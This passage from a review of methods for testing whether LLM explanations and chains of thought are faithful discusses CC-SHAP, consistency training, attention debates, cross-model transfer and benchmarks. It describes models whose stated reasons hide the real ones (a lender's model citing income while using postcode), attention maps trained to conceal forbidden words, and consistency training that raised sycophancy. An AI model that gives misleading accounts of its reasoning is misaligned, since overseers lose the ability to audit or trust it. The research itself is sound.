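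Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as the same camera. The models also had to score how much each part of the records mattered and supply an edit that would reverse the decision. Their explanations were often unstable across three prompts: a direct request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten solved examples. This shows that explanations depend on how one asks for them. It doesn't show that rewording a request without changing its content would alter them, because the solved examples also gave the models explanations they could imitate.

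### Consistent but wrong, or faithful but varied

An explanation can be consistent across runs and wordings and still be wrong. For example, the lender's model might decide by postcode alone but write "income is too low" in all ten runs, however the auditor words the question.

Pawar and colleagues found signs of this problem even after the fixed list had made explanations fairly repeatable. In 57.6% of adviser recommendations, at least one uncited feature had a higher necessity score than the lowest-scoring cited feature. This figure probably overstates the failures, because it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score is based on only three runs. Prompting the model to combine several explanations into one didn't reliably bring the cited features closer to the ones that mattered.

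Explanations can also be faithful even when they differ across runs. A model might begin its chain of thought with the applicant's income in half of its runs and with her job changes in the other half, and each opening might lead it to reject her for that reason. The explanations would differ, but each could accurately describe its own run. Requiring the same explanation every time would penalise the model for reporting a real difference between runs.

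Post-hoc explanations allow a cleaner check, because researchers can keep one answer fixed and sample several explanations of it. The model has already computed the answer, so any disagreement between the explanations arises when it generates them. Two explanations that differ might both be faithful if they describe different parts of the same process, but not if they contradict each other.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

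*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposed CC-SHAP, which works for both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. CC-SHAP uses them to divide the probability of the model's output among the words of the input.

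Suppose an application contains only an income and a postcode, and the model gives rejection a probability of 0.2 with both masked, 0.4 with only the income visible, 0.6 with only the postcode visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The postcode adds 0.4 if we reveal it first and 0.5 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The income adds 0.2 if we reveal it first and 0.3 if we reveal it second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, which is the total rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

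For longer inputs, the Shapley value averages a word's contribution over every order in which one could reveal the words. With n words there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 2n + 1. They then convert each value φ into a share:

Share of word j = φ_j / sum of |φ| over all input words

An explanation consists of many tokens, so they calculate the shares for each one and average them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the answer's shares a and the explanation's shares e:

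CC-SHAP = sum of a_j × e_j / (√(sum of a_j²) × √(sum of e_j²))

It ranges from −1 to 1. Consider an application of three words:

| Input word | Share for the answer | Share for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4417 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| renter | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| unemployed | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The numerator is 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.21. Both lists have the same sum of squares, 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, so the score is 0.21 / 0.46 ≈ 0.46.

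The explanation reverses the order of importance, but the cosine similarity still looks like moderate agreement. Cosine similarity can't fall below zero when all the shares are positive. Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, would be −1.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, found that the choice of similarity measure matters. They sampled five post-hoc explanations of each answer and scored the input words with two methods that need less computation: LIME, which masks words at random, and a gradient-based method. For Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, using LIME, the average Spearman correlation between the word scores for the explanation and those for the answer was 0.05 for the least consistent of the five explanations and 0.32 for the most consistent. The corresponding cosine similarities were 0.08 and 0.09. Picking the best and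 worst of five always produces some gap, and LIME's random masking adds noise, but cosine similarity barely distinguished the explanations.

The two scoring methods also gave different results. On the same questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with gradients, while the average cosine similarity was 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with gradients. The model therefore looked more consistent with gradients when measured by Spearman correlation, but more consistent with LIME when measured by cosine similarity. Admoni and colleagues then trained models to prefer their more consistent explanations. The improvement carried over to other datasets but not from one scoring method to the other.

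Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times and found that CC-SHAP scores changed very little between runs, while scores on the older tests varied widely. They take this as evidence that CC-SHAP is robust. But Admoni and colleagues' results suggest that the scores may be stable because cosine similarity, which CC-SHAP uses, is insensitive to differences between explanations. Stable scores also don't show whether CC-SHAP can distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Testing that requires cases where it is known which explanations are faithful.

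Another weakness of CC-SHAP is that it ignores what the explanation claims. A model has to draw on the postcode to write "the postcode played no part". If the postcode did decide the answer, this false sentence could raise the score.

### Whether output tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank object that earlier tests measure only self-consistency, because a model's answer and explanation could agree even if different parts of the model produced them. On this view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Madsen and colleagues' checks, in which a model classifies its own edited text, also measure only self-consistency, and Parcalabescu and Frank say the same of their own test, CC-SHAP.

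They support the argument by running the tests on the same 11 models. These are some of the results on 100 sentence pairs from e-SNLI. Except in the last row, the figures are the percentages of cases that each test counts as faithful:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Biasing hint | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
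| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 7B counts as faithful in 1% or 65% of cases, depending on the test. At least one of the tests could still measure faithfulness even though they disagree. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits, so it passes the tests that count an unchanged answer as faithful and fails those that require a changed one. The models were also mostly guessing, since their accuracy with a chain of thought ranged from 32% to 42% on a task with three options. This makes the table weak evidence about how the tests would behave on models that can do the task.

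The conceptual argument is stronger. Siegel and colleagues answer part of it by replying that a changed output reveals a dependence in the true process. An auditor looking for discrimination may not need to know more than that.

Editing the input can't always test an explanation's claims about the method a model used. Suppose one model subtracts rent and repayments from income, while another has memorised which combinations of these figures lenders reject. Both write "After rent, she can't afford the repayments", and both make the same decision on every application, so no edit to the input could show that only the first did the calculation.

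An answer can depend on a feature in more than one sense. Besides necessity, Pawar and colleagues measured sufficiency, which is how often the answer stays the same when they keep a feature and remove the other changeable features. In the adviser task, the rankings of the cited features by necessity and by sufficiency correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. An explanation that names "the most important feature" could therefore be right in one sense and wrong in the other. Accordingly, Pawar and colleagues claim to measure observable dependence, not the model's internal computations.

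Looking inside the model wouldn't immediately show whether an explanation is faithful either. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that nobody knows how far the parameters behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Their claim that faithfulness requires consistency also needs qualifying, since a faithful explanation should change when the process that produces the answer changes.

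### Training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues propose making self-consistency a training objective. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can miss a contradiction between two responses that each look reasonable. They add a function φ that scores related inputs and outputs together, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One version of the objective is

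Training score = ordinary training score + λ × average of φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts.

For a chain of thought, researchers would change the factor given as decisive and check whether the new answer fits the stated reasoning. If the stated reason for rejecting an applicant is her low income, but the lender's model still rejects her when her income is high, φ is −1. This would penalise the consistently wrong model described above. However, the model could satisfy the objective by starting to use income as well, while still using the postcode without mentioning it.

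A model can also be consistent without being useful, for example by rejecting everyone under every wording. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that models might become overly cautious to avoid contradictions, and they recommend training for helpfulness at the same time. They leave open how much flexibility a model would lose. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built to study such flaws.

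## Comparing explanations between models

The consistency checks so far compare a model with itself, but an auditor could also compare two models. In a same-answer comparison, she takes a case that both models decide the same way, such as an applicant they both reject, and checks whether they give the same reason. In a transfer test, she gives one model's chain of thought to the other and checks whether it reaches the same decision. Both tests measure agreement between models, and neither ranks them by faithfulness. Such rankings can reverse with the choice of judge, as happened in the hint tests.

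### When models agree on the answer

The model assumption holds that models that make the same decisions reason alike, so if a method explains them differently, that counts against the method. Researchers used this argument in a dispute about attention. Many text classifiers gave each input word an attention weight, with weights that added up to 1, and people read these weights as a heat map of which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took one input at a time and searched for very different weights that would barely change the output. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. Suppose the lender's model gives income, employment and postcode weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Swapping the weights of income and postcode gives a divergence of 0.31. Jain and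 Wallace found alternatives with a high divergence for many inputs.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) objects that there are practically unlimited sets of weights to choose from, so it isn't surprising that several give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, set a harder task. They trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions on all the training inputs while attending to different words. For each input, training minimises

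Loss = distance between the two models' predictions − λ × divergence between their attention weights

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. Wiegreffe and Pinter then plotted how far the predictions drifted as the attention weights moved apart. If the weights could move a long way before the predictions changed much, they were easy to manipulate. The adversaries that they report had an average divergence above 0.4, more than in the swap of income and postcode.

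*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the method on classification tasks, but could not get different attention weights on question answering or on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Where it does work, someone could use the same kind of training to deceive. *Learning to Deceive* trained models to put little attention on forbidden words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. A lender could in principle train a model that uses the postcode while its attention map gives the postcode almost no weight.

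### Why different explanations can both be right

The model assumption can fail, because one model may use income and another postcode to reach the same decisions. Assuming that each explanation is meant to cover everything that mattered, there are four cases:

| | Explanations match | Explanations differ |
|---|---|---|
| Models took the same route | Both may be right | At least one is wrong |
| Models took different routes | At least one is wrong | Both may be right |

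The explanations and answers alone don't show which row applies. Under the model assumption, models that make the same decisions always belong in the top row. The assumption therefore favours methods that ignore the model. For example, a method that printed "income is too low" for every rejection would never give different explanations for two models that make the same decisions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary could belong in either row. They trained it to attend to different words than the original model did, so it may also have computed its answers differently, in which case both heat maps could be accurate. Or the two models may have differed only in attention weights that had no effect on the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) gives some evidence for this second possibility. It found that when an adversary's predictions stayed close to the original model's, so did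 its "effective" attention weights, which leave out the part of the attention that can't influence the result. If the second possibility is correct, the effective weights might be a good explanation even though the raw weights were a poor one.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that Wiegreffe and Pinter also used the model assumption in favour of attention, to show that some attention weights carry useful information about a model's behaviour.

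### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Models can end up with different explanations even without adversarial training. In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) trained 200 versions of CamemBERT, a French language model, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. The versions differed only in their random seed, which controls such things as the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The researchers compared the 100 most accurate versions, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, on texts that all 100 classified the same way.

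The explanation for each answer came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output to give every input word a relevance score. The same model and text always produce the same scores, so any difference between explanations comes from training.

For one text of 51 words, the comparison covered the seven highest-scoring words in each model's explanation. When training had changed only the final classification layer, just ten different words appeared in the top sevens of all 100 models. When training had changed the whole network, most of the words in the text appeared in at least one model's top seven.

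In a follow-up, *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on ten more texts, again with 100 models. They correlated each model's word scores with the average of the other models' scores. The typical correlation was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news texts but only 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion pieces. It was lower for every text when they kept only each model's top word. By contrast, the 42 people who classified the same texts and highlighted their reasons agreed more on opinion pieces than on news. People can give the same answer for different reasons without misreporting those reasons, and the same may be true of models.

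Bogaert and colleagues conclude that "agreement on outputs does not imply convergence in reasoning". But this conclusion depends on their assumption that the relevance scores are reasonably faithful. Someone who accepted the model assumption could instead take the same correlations as evidence that the scores are unfaithful, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which assumption is wrong.

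The model assumption is poorly supported here, since models with equal accuracy can make different decisions. On one opinion piece, 43 of the 100 models answered "opinion" and 57 answered "news". Models that disagree about one text may well use different cues even on texts where they agree.

Deleting a word from the input and measuring how each model's probabilities change could provide better evidence. Suppose one model's explanation ranks "unfortunately" as the most important word and another's ranks it near the bottom. If deleting the word changes the first model's probabilities much more than the second's, the difference between the explanations reflects a real difference between the models. If the deletion affects both equally, at least one ranking is suspect.

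Averaging explanations over many models could hide such differences. If half the models use income and half use postcode, the average gives equal weight to both and describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues suggest looking for groups of models with similar explanations. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) likewise examines a sample of explanations from repeated training runs, rather than analysing a single trained model.

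These studies concern word scores. Bogaert and colleagues excluded chains of thought because a model can justify the same answer in different ways. An auditor would therefore need to know how much each model's chains of thought vary from run to run before comparing those of two models.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested how chains of thought transfer among five open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They inserted one model's chain of thought in place of another's, then had the second model answer. One set of 100 questions required calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, and another 100 required finding the rule behind five pairs of inputs and outputs.

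Consistency is how often two models give the same answer after reading the same chain. On the clinical questions, it rose from a baseline of 25% to 66%. On the rule questions, where the researchers scored similarity of meaning instead of exact matches, it rose from 54% to 62%. The 62% came from chains in which two models proposed candidates for each sentence and a third selected the least surprising one.

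Different models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer because they were given the same chain of thought. On the clinical questions, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 45% with an empty chain of thought to 24% with chains from the smallest model.

Further training could also raise consistency without raising accuracy. After a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model underwent reinforcement learning on the clinical task, its chains raised the five readers' consistency from 11% to 39%. The readers' average accuracy hardly changed, going from 30% to 29%.

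This kind of transfer test doesn't check whether a chain reflects the reasoning of the model that wrote it. Suppose the lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but writes, "After rent, she can't cover the repayments, so reject." Five other models might read this and all reject her, giving perfect transfer for an unfaithful chain. If the chain had instead given her postcode as the reason, the other models might have ignored it and approved her, so the faithful chain would have transferred worse.

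### Answers stated in the text

A chain of thought can also transfer to a second model because that model copies its conclusion. If the first model is right 80% of the time and always states its answer, a second model that only copies the answer will also be right 80% of the time, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

To prevent this, Pal and colleagues had a separate model, o4-mini, delete every sentence that stated the answer and keep the rest word for word. The control made most difference to the smallest reader, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. This was its accuracy on the clinical questions:

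| Author of the chain | Full chain | Answer sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 41% | 34% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 31% |

With an empty chain, the small model scored 10%, so GPT-OSS's full chains added 29 points. Removing the answers from those chains took away 13 points, almost half of that gain. But across all five models that read the chains, removing the answers from these three models' chains lowered average accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points, so copying answers doesn't explain most of the transfer.

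Deleting the answer from a chain of thought may still leave nearly all the information needed to work it out. If a clinical score is the sum of four numbers and the chain lists all four, a reader can add them to get the score.

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined when a chain of thought becomes useful to another model. Three stronger models, the providers, wrote chains for four weaker ones, the receivers. The researchers split each chain into ten parts and revealed them cumulatively. At each stage, the receiver either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

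Receivers given complete chains were almost as accurate as the providers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME (a mathematics competition), 0.46 on MMLU-Pro (exam questions), and 3.63 on ZebraLogic (logic grids). Using its own reasoning, the weakest receiver solved 16% of the AIME problems, while the providers solved between 70% and 84%.

Much of the receivers' success on AIME came from reading the answer in the provider's chain of thought. When receivers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the solution. This figure covers only cases where the provider was right and the receiver answered correctly at least once.

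The other tasks gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of receivers' first correct answers came before the chain gave the answer, probably because receivers often knew it or could guess it from the options. On ZebraLogic, 40.1% came before the chain gave the complete solution, but receivers had seen an average of 82.8% of the grid's entries when they first got the whole grid right. A control that removed only complete solutions would leave those entries in the chain.

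Receivers needed much less of the answer when they could continue reasoning. On AIME, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer. Receivers could solve some of these problems alone, so not every success was due to the chain. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at the 494 cases where a receiver failed without any of the chain but succeeded with a part that didn't yet contain the answer. In about half, the text had supplied an approach, such as a useful equation, and in most of the others it had supplied intermediate results.

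Cutting a chain off before the answer appears is therefore another way to rule out copying, but it is dependable only if the answer is easy to detect. Once copying is ruled out, the result is evidence that the text contains useful reasoning about the problem. Cheng and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the chain faithfully explains the provider's behaviour.

### Whether a chain tells us about its author

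Hong and Roth ran a transfer test that comes closer to faithfulness, because it measures predictions of a particular model. As in their main experiment, GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to a new question. This time, they sometimes gave it a different model's chain of thought. The table shows how many percentage points each chain added to its accuracy:

| Author of the chain | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
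|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth point out that Llama's chains added 24.0 points for Llama itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two models. But this compares predictions of different models, and one model may be easier to predict than another. Mistral's chains even added more for Llama and Qwen than for Mistral. A fairer comparison keeps the predicted model fixed and changes the author, which means reading down the columns:

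Author's advantage = gain from the model's own chains − average gain from other models' chains

For Llama, this advantage is 24.0 − (19.0 + 22.8) / 2 = 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. Each model's own chains did best in its column, but the smallest margin, between Qwen's and Mistral's chains for predicting Qwen, is about five of the 1,204 questions.

If a chain helps equally with every model, it carries information about the task, perhaps a fact from the passage that any competent model would use. Only the extra help it gives with the model that wrote it might reflect information about that particular model. That extra help was small here, because other models' chains provided roughly 90% of the gain. Some of the shared gain could still reflect accurate description, as with Mayne and colleagues' substitute explanations.

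The gains also include the benefit from leaked answers, because Hong and Roth didn't remove those answers from the explanations. Their published prompts gave GPT-5 mini the questions but not the Wikipedia passage. Showing the model the passage both with and without the explanation would remove most of the benefit from leaks.

Even the advantage of a model's own explanation over another model's can be hard to interpret. If Mistral and Llama answered the original question differently, Mistral's chain would support a different answer from the one the predictor was told Llama gave. That could mislead the predictor and make Llama's own chain look better, even if that chain contained no information specific to Llama. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by taking substitute explanations only from models that had given the same answer.

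## Testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

The tests described so far often contradict one another, as Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison showed. To find out which tests to trust, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. A model's real reasons are normally hidden, but researchers can sometimes plant one.

### Giving a model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do this with false facts. Suppose the question is whether Paris is the capital of France:

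1. They edit two copies of a model. One now holds that Berlin is the capital of France, and the other that London is.
2. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. They take one explanation that cites Berlin and one that cites London.
4. They give both explanations to the Berlin copy and have the metric score each. The explanation that cites Berlin should score higher.

Both explanations are false, equally fluent and in favour of the same answer, so a metric can't pick the right one by checking facts or judging style. The share of pairs that it ranks correctly is its diagnosticity, a measure that Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022 for heat maps. Ties count as half:

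Diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

If the faithful explanation scores higher in five of ten pairs, ties in three and scores lower in two, diagnosticity is (5 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.65. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

In the main experiments, the editing consists of stating the false fact in the prompt and telling the model to use it. The researchers built four tasks:

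- **Fact-checking:** Is Rihanna a singer? One copy holds that she is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer.
- **Analogy:** Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? Both copies know that Paris is a city in France, but one holds that the capital is Lyon. For that copy, an explanation about capitals is unfaithful and one about cities is faithful.
- **Counting:** How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? The answer is two, and it stays two for a copy that takes the countertop for a fruit and the grape for furniture.
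- **Multi-step reasoning:** Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? Eastwood has seven, and Baldwin has three in one copy and four in the other.

They tested six metrics: simulatability, the four chain edits devised by Lanham and colleagues, and CC-SHAP. The table has seven rows because CC-SHAP works on both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Gemma 2 9B and then for Qwen2.5 7B:

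| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
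| Adding mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |

Of the 56 scores, 16 were no better than chance. Filler tokens was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. On the multi-step questions, no other metric clearly beat chance with both models. Results for larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent trend with size.

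### Ties and finer scores

Simulatability scored almost exactly 0.5 everywhere because it nearly always produced a tie. This version of the test measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer to the same question. "No, because Berlin is the capital" and "No, because London is the capital" both reveal the answer, so they tie. The result is therefore little evidence about the prediction tests described earlier, which use altered inputs. An altered question, such as whether Berlin is the capital of France, would have distinguished the two explanations.

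Yes-or-no versions of the chain edits have the same problem. If replacing either explanation with dots leaves the answer at "No", both get the same score. The scores in the table come from a continuous version, which measures how far the edit lowers the probability of the model's answer. These are Qwen's results with each version:

| Metric | Fact-checking, yes-or-no | Fact-checking, continuous | Counting, yes-or-no | Counting, continuous |
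|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.496 | 0.756 | 0.488 | 0.566 |
| Filler tokens | 0.500 | 0.828 | 0.444 | 0.630 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.534 | 0.517 | 0.614 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.571 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.425 |

Continuous scores did better than yes-or-no scores, except for paraphrasing. This is consistent with Siegel and colleagues' finding that a yes-or-no version of their insertion test lost little information, because they averaged over many insertions, whereas diagnosticity requires a metric to separate two explanations of a single answer.

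### How the scoring rules changed the ranking

The published results differ greatly from those in Zaman and Srivastava's earlier version, which concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. That version counted ties as failures, so simulatability scored 0.013 for Qwen on fact-checking instead of 0.501. If both versions used the same pairs, about 98% of them were ties. The earlier version also included a seventh metric, the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, which scored close to zero throughout. The researchers later dropped that test as unsuitable. It requires the model to write a new explanation after each change to the input, so it can't score an explanation that someone else supplies.

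A change in how the chain-editing tests score rising probabilities probably mattered more. The earlier version counted any change in the answer's probability, up or down. The published version counts a fall as evidence of faithfulness and a rise as evidence against it. For Gemma on fact-checking, the filler-token score went from 0.280 to 0.893. The new rule for ties could have raised it to at most 0.64, so the rest of the increase must have another cause.

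The new rule makes sense for filler tokens, since a chain whose removal makes the answer more likely wasn't supporting that answer. It suits paraphrasing less well, because that test is supposed to reward an answer that stays the same after rewording, but the published formula gives a higher score if rewording makes the answer more likely. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the diagnosticity of paraphrasing on the counting task fell from 0.936 to 0.137. Paraphrasing had been the most reliable metric in the earlier version, and this formula may partly explain its poor results in the published table.

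### Whether the planted reasons took hold

All of this assumes that the model uses the false fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked by measuring how predictable each explanation was to the edited model, expecting the faithful one to be more predictable. It was in nearly every fact-checking pair but in fewer than half the analogy pairs, perhaps because the model's existing knowledge of capitals conflicted with the planted facts. They call the analogy results, which include CC-SHAP's best score of 0.939, unreliable.

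The model also doesn't always give the answer that the explanations are meant to explain. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. According to the explanation, it can't have been, because he died before it was published, but the model still gave "yes" a probability of 0.59.

Fact-checking may be an easier test than it looks. The prompt states the false fact, one explanation repeats it and the other contradicts it, so a metric could pick the right explanation based only on which one agrees with the prompt. The measure of surprise picked the right one in nearly every pair, more often than any of the faithfulness metrics, although nobody proposes it as a test of faithfulness.

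The best filler-token results seem open to this objection. In a variant of the test, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole explanation with a single row of three dots, which raised Qwen's score on fact-checking from 0.828 to 0.948. But once the dots are in place, the two explanations leave behind identical text. If p is the probability of "No", the difference between their scores is

[p(with Berlin explanation) − p(with dots)] − [p(with London explanation) − p(with dots)] = p(with Berlin explanation) − p(with London explanation)

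The dots cancel out because the metric only compares how confident the model is after reading each explanation. The model will be more confident after an explanation that agrees with its prompt. This would explain why Qwen scored exactly 0.948 whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks.

A better check is to put the false fact in the model's weights, so the explanation can't simply repeat the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava did this with an editing method called MEMIT. Qwen's filler-token score fell to about chance on both fact-checking (0.498) and counting (0.496). The fact-checking result is hard to interpret because MEMIT's edits often failed there. On counting, the score fell from 0.630 even though the edits took hold better than the prompts had. Outside fact-checking, the researchers found no significant difference between editing by prompt and editing with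 MEMIT, so the counting result casts doubt on the metric but doesn't refute it.

### Explanations written for the test

The explanations were also artificial. Researchers wrote them from templates or with GPT-4o so that each stated the planted fact, because a model's own explanation may never mention that fact, and then nobody can say whether it is faithful. When they used Qwen's own explanations, filler tokens scored only 0.485 on fact-checking, and paraphrasing did best overall.

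Zaman and Srivastava report that the difference between artificial and model-written explanations was not statistically significant, and they consider the artificial ones a strong alternative. Still, the filler tokens metric's drop from 0.828 to 0.485 is large. It could mean that the metric doesn't work on realistic text, or that many of the supposedly faithful explanations weren't faithful. In either case, the good scores are for explanations of a sentence or two built around one fact, whereas a reasoning model's chain of thought may run to several pages, with some steps that mattered and others that didn't.

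The method also works only with metrics that score each supplied explanation separately. This excludes hint tests, which evaluate what the model itself writes, and correlations calculated over a whole dataset, such as the one Siegel and colleagues use.

### Comparing metrics with human labels

Another approach is to have people label real chains of thought. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. The task is to judge whether a given chain is faithful, which is what a user with a single answer needs to know. The researchers tested eleven detection methods, including edits to the chain, measures based on the model's probabilities, and language-model judges. Detection was harder in subjects that require a lot of knowledge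 and in chains from more advanced models.

Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds. They first worked separately, recording whether each chain was faithful, how confident they were and, if it was unfaithful, which steps made it so. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle.

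The two experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so their final agreement was bound to be high. The final kappas range from 0.81 to 0.97, which is usually considered excellent. Their first-round agreement would be better evidence of whether a third expert would reach the same labels.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement also applies to the labels, since the experts could read only the text. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's true reasoning process is unobservable, but argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible traces. Oddly, they cite Jacovi and Goldberg, among others, in support.

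Some signs in a chain of thought are good evidence that it is unfaithful. If a chain argues for option C and the model then answers D, the chain can't fully explain the answer. Step skipping, the most common fault the experts recorded, at 24.36%, is much weaker evidence, because a model may skip a step just to be brief. Labels based on such signs will also miss a well-written false explanation. For example, "She earns 900, the repayments are 400 and her rent is 600, so reject" contains no visible fault, even if the model based its decision on her postcode.

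The published counts suggest that the labels partly follow the quality of the reasoning:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

Chains with wrong answers were more than twice as likely to be labeled "unfaithful". Models may describe their reasoning less accurately when they make mistakes, but experts may also find it easier to see faults in a chain that ends in a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues stress instead that correctness and faithfulness often don't match. They say that nearly 40% of cases fall outside the largest group, right answers with faithful chains, but by their own counts the figure is 49%.

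A metric that matches these labels is good at finding faults that a careful reader would notice. That is useful, but scoring metrics against them favors language-model judges, which read the same text as the experts, over tests that intervene on the model. If an intervention correctly shows that a chain of thought that reads smoothly had no effect on the answer, the benchmark may count that result as an error.

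### Training on one metric and measuring the rest

If several metrics measure the same property, improving a model on one of them should improve it on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought from a model, scored them with one metric, and picked the highest- and lowest-scoring chains. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and measured the change on every metric:

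Transfer from metric A to metric B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

Sun and colleagues used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). Five of their six metrics, the four chain edits and CC-SHAP, measure contextual faithfulness. The sixth, the unlearning test, measures parametric faithfulness. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation. They left out hint tests because the results depend so much on the judge.

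| Trained on | Evaluated on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One chain edit | Another chain edit | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One chain edit | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Chain edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

Transfer was least reliable among the chain edits, even though these tests look the most alike. Training on added mistakes improved scores on the other chain edits in only 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA but in 14 of 18 on LogiQA. It worsened paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases across the two datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it. Training a model to react to mistakes may also make it react to harmless changes in wording.

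Combining two trained models made this conflict clearer. When the researchers merged the versions of Llama 3.1 8B they had trained on early answering and on filler tokens, the early-answering score on OpenBookQA rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler-token score from 0.15 to 0.38. But the paraphrasing score, which should be as close to zero as possible, moved further away, from −0.022 to −0.040.

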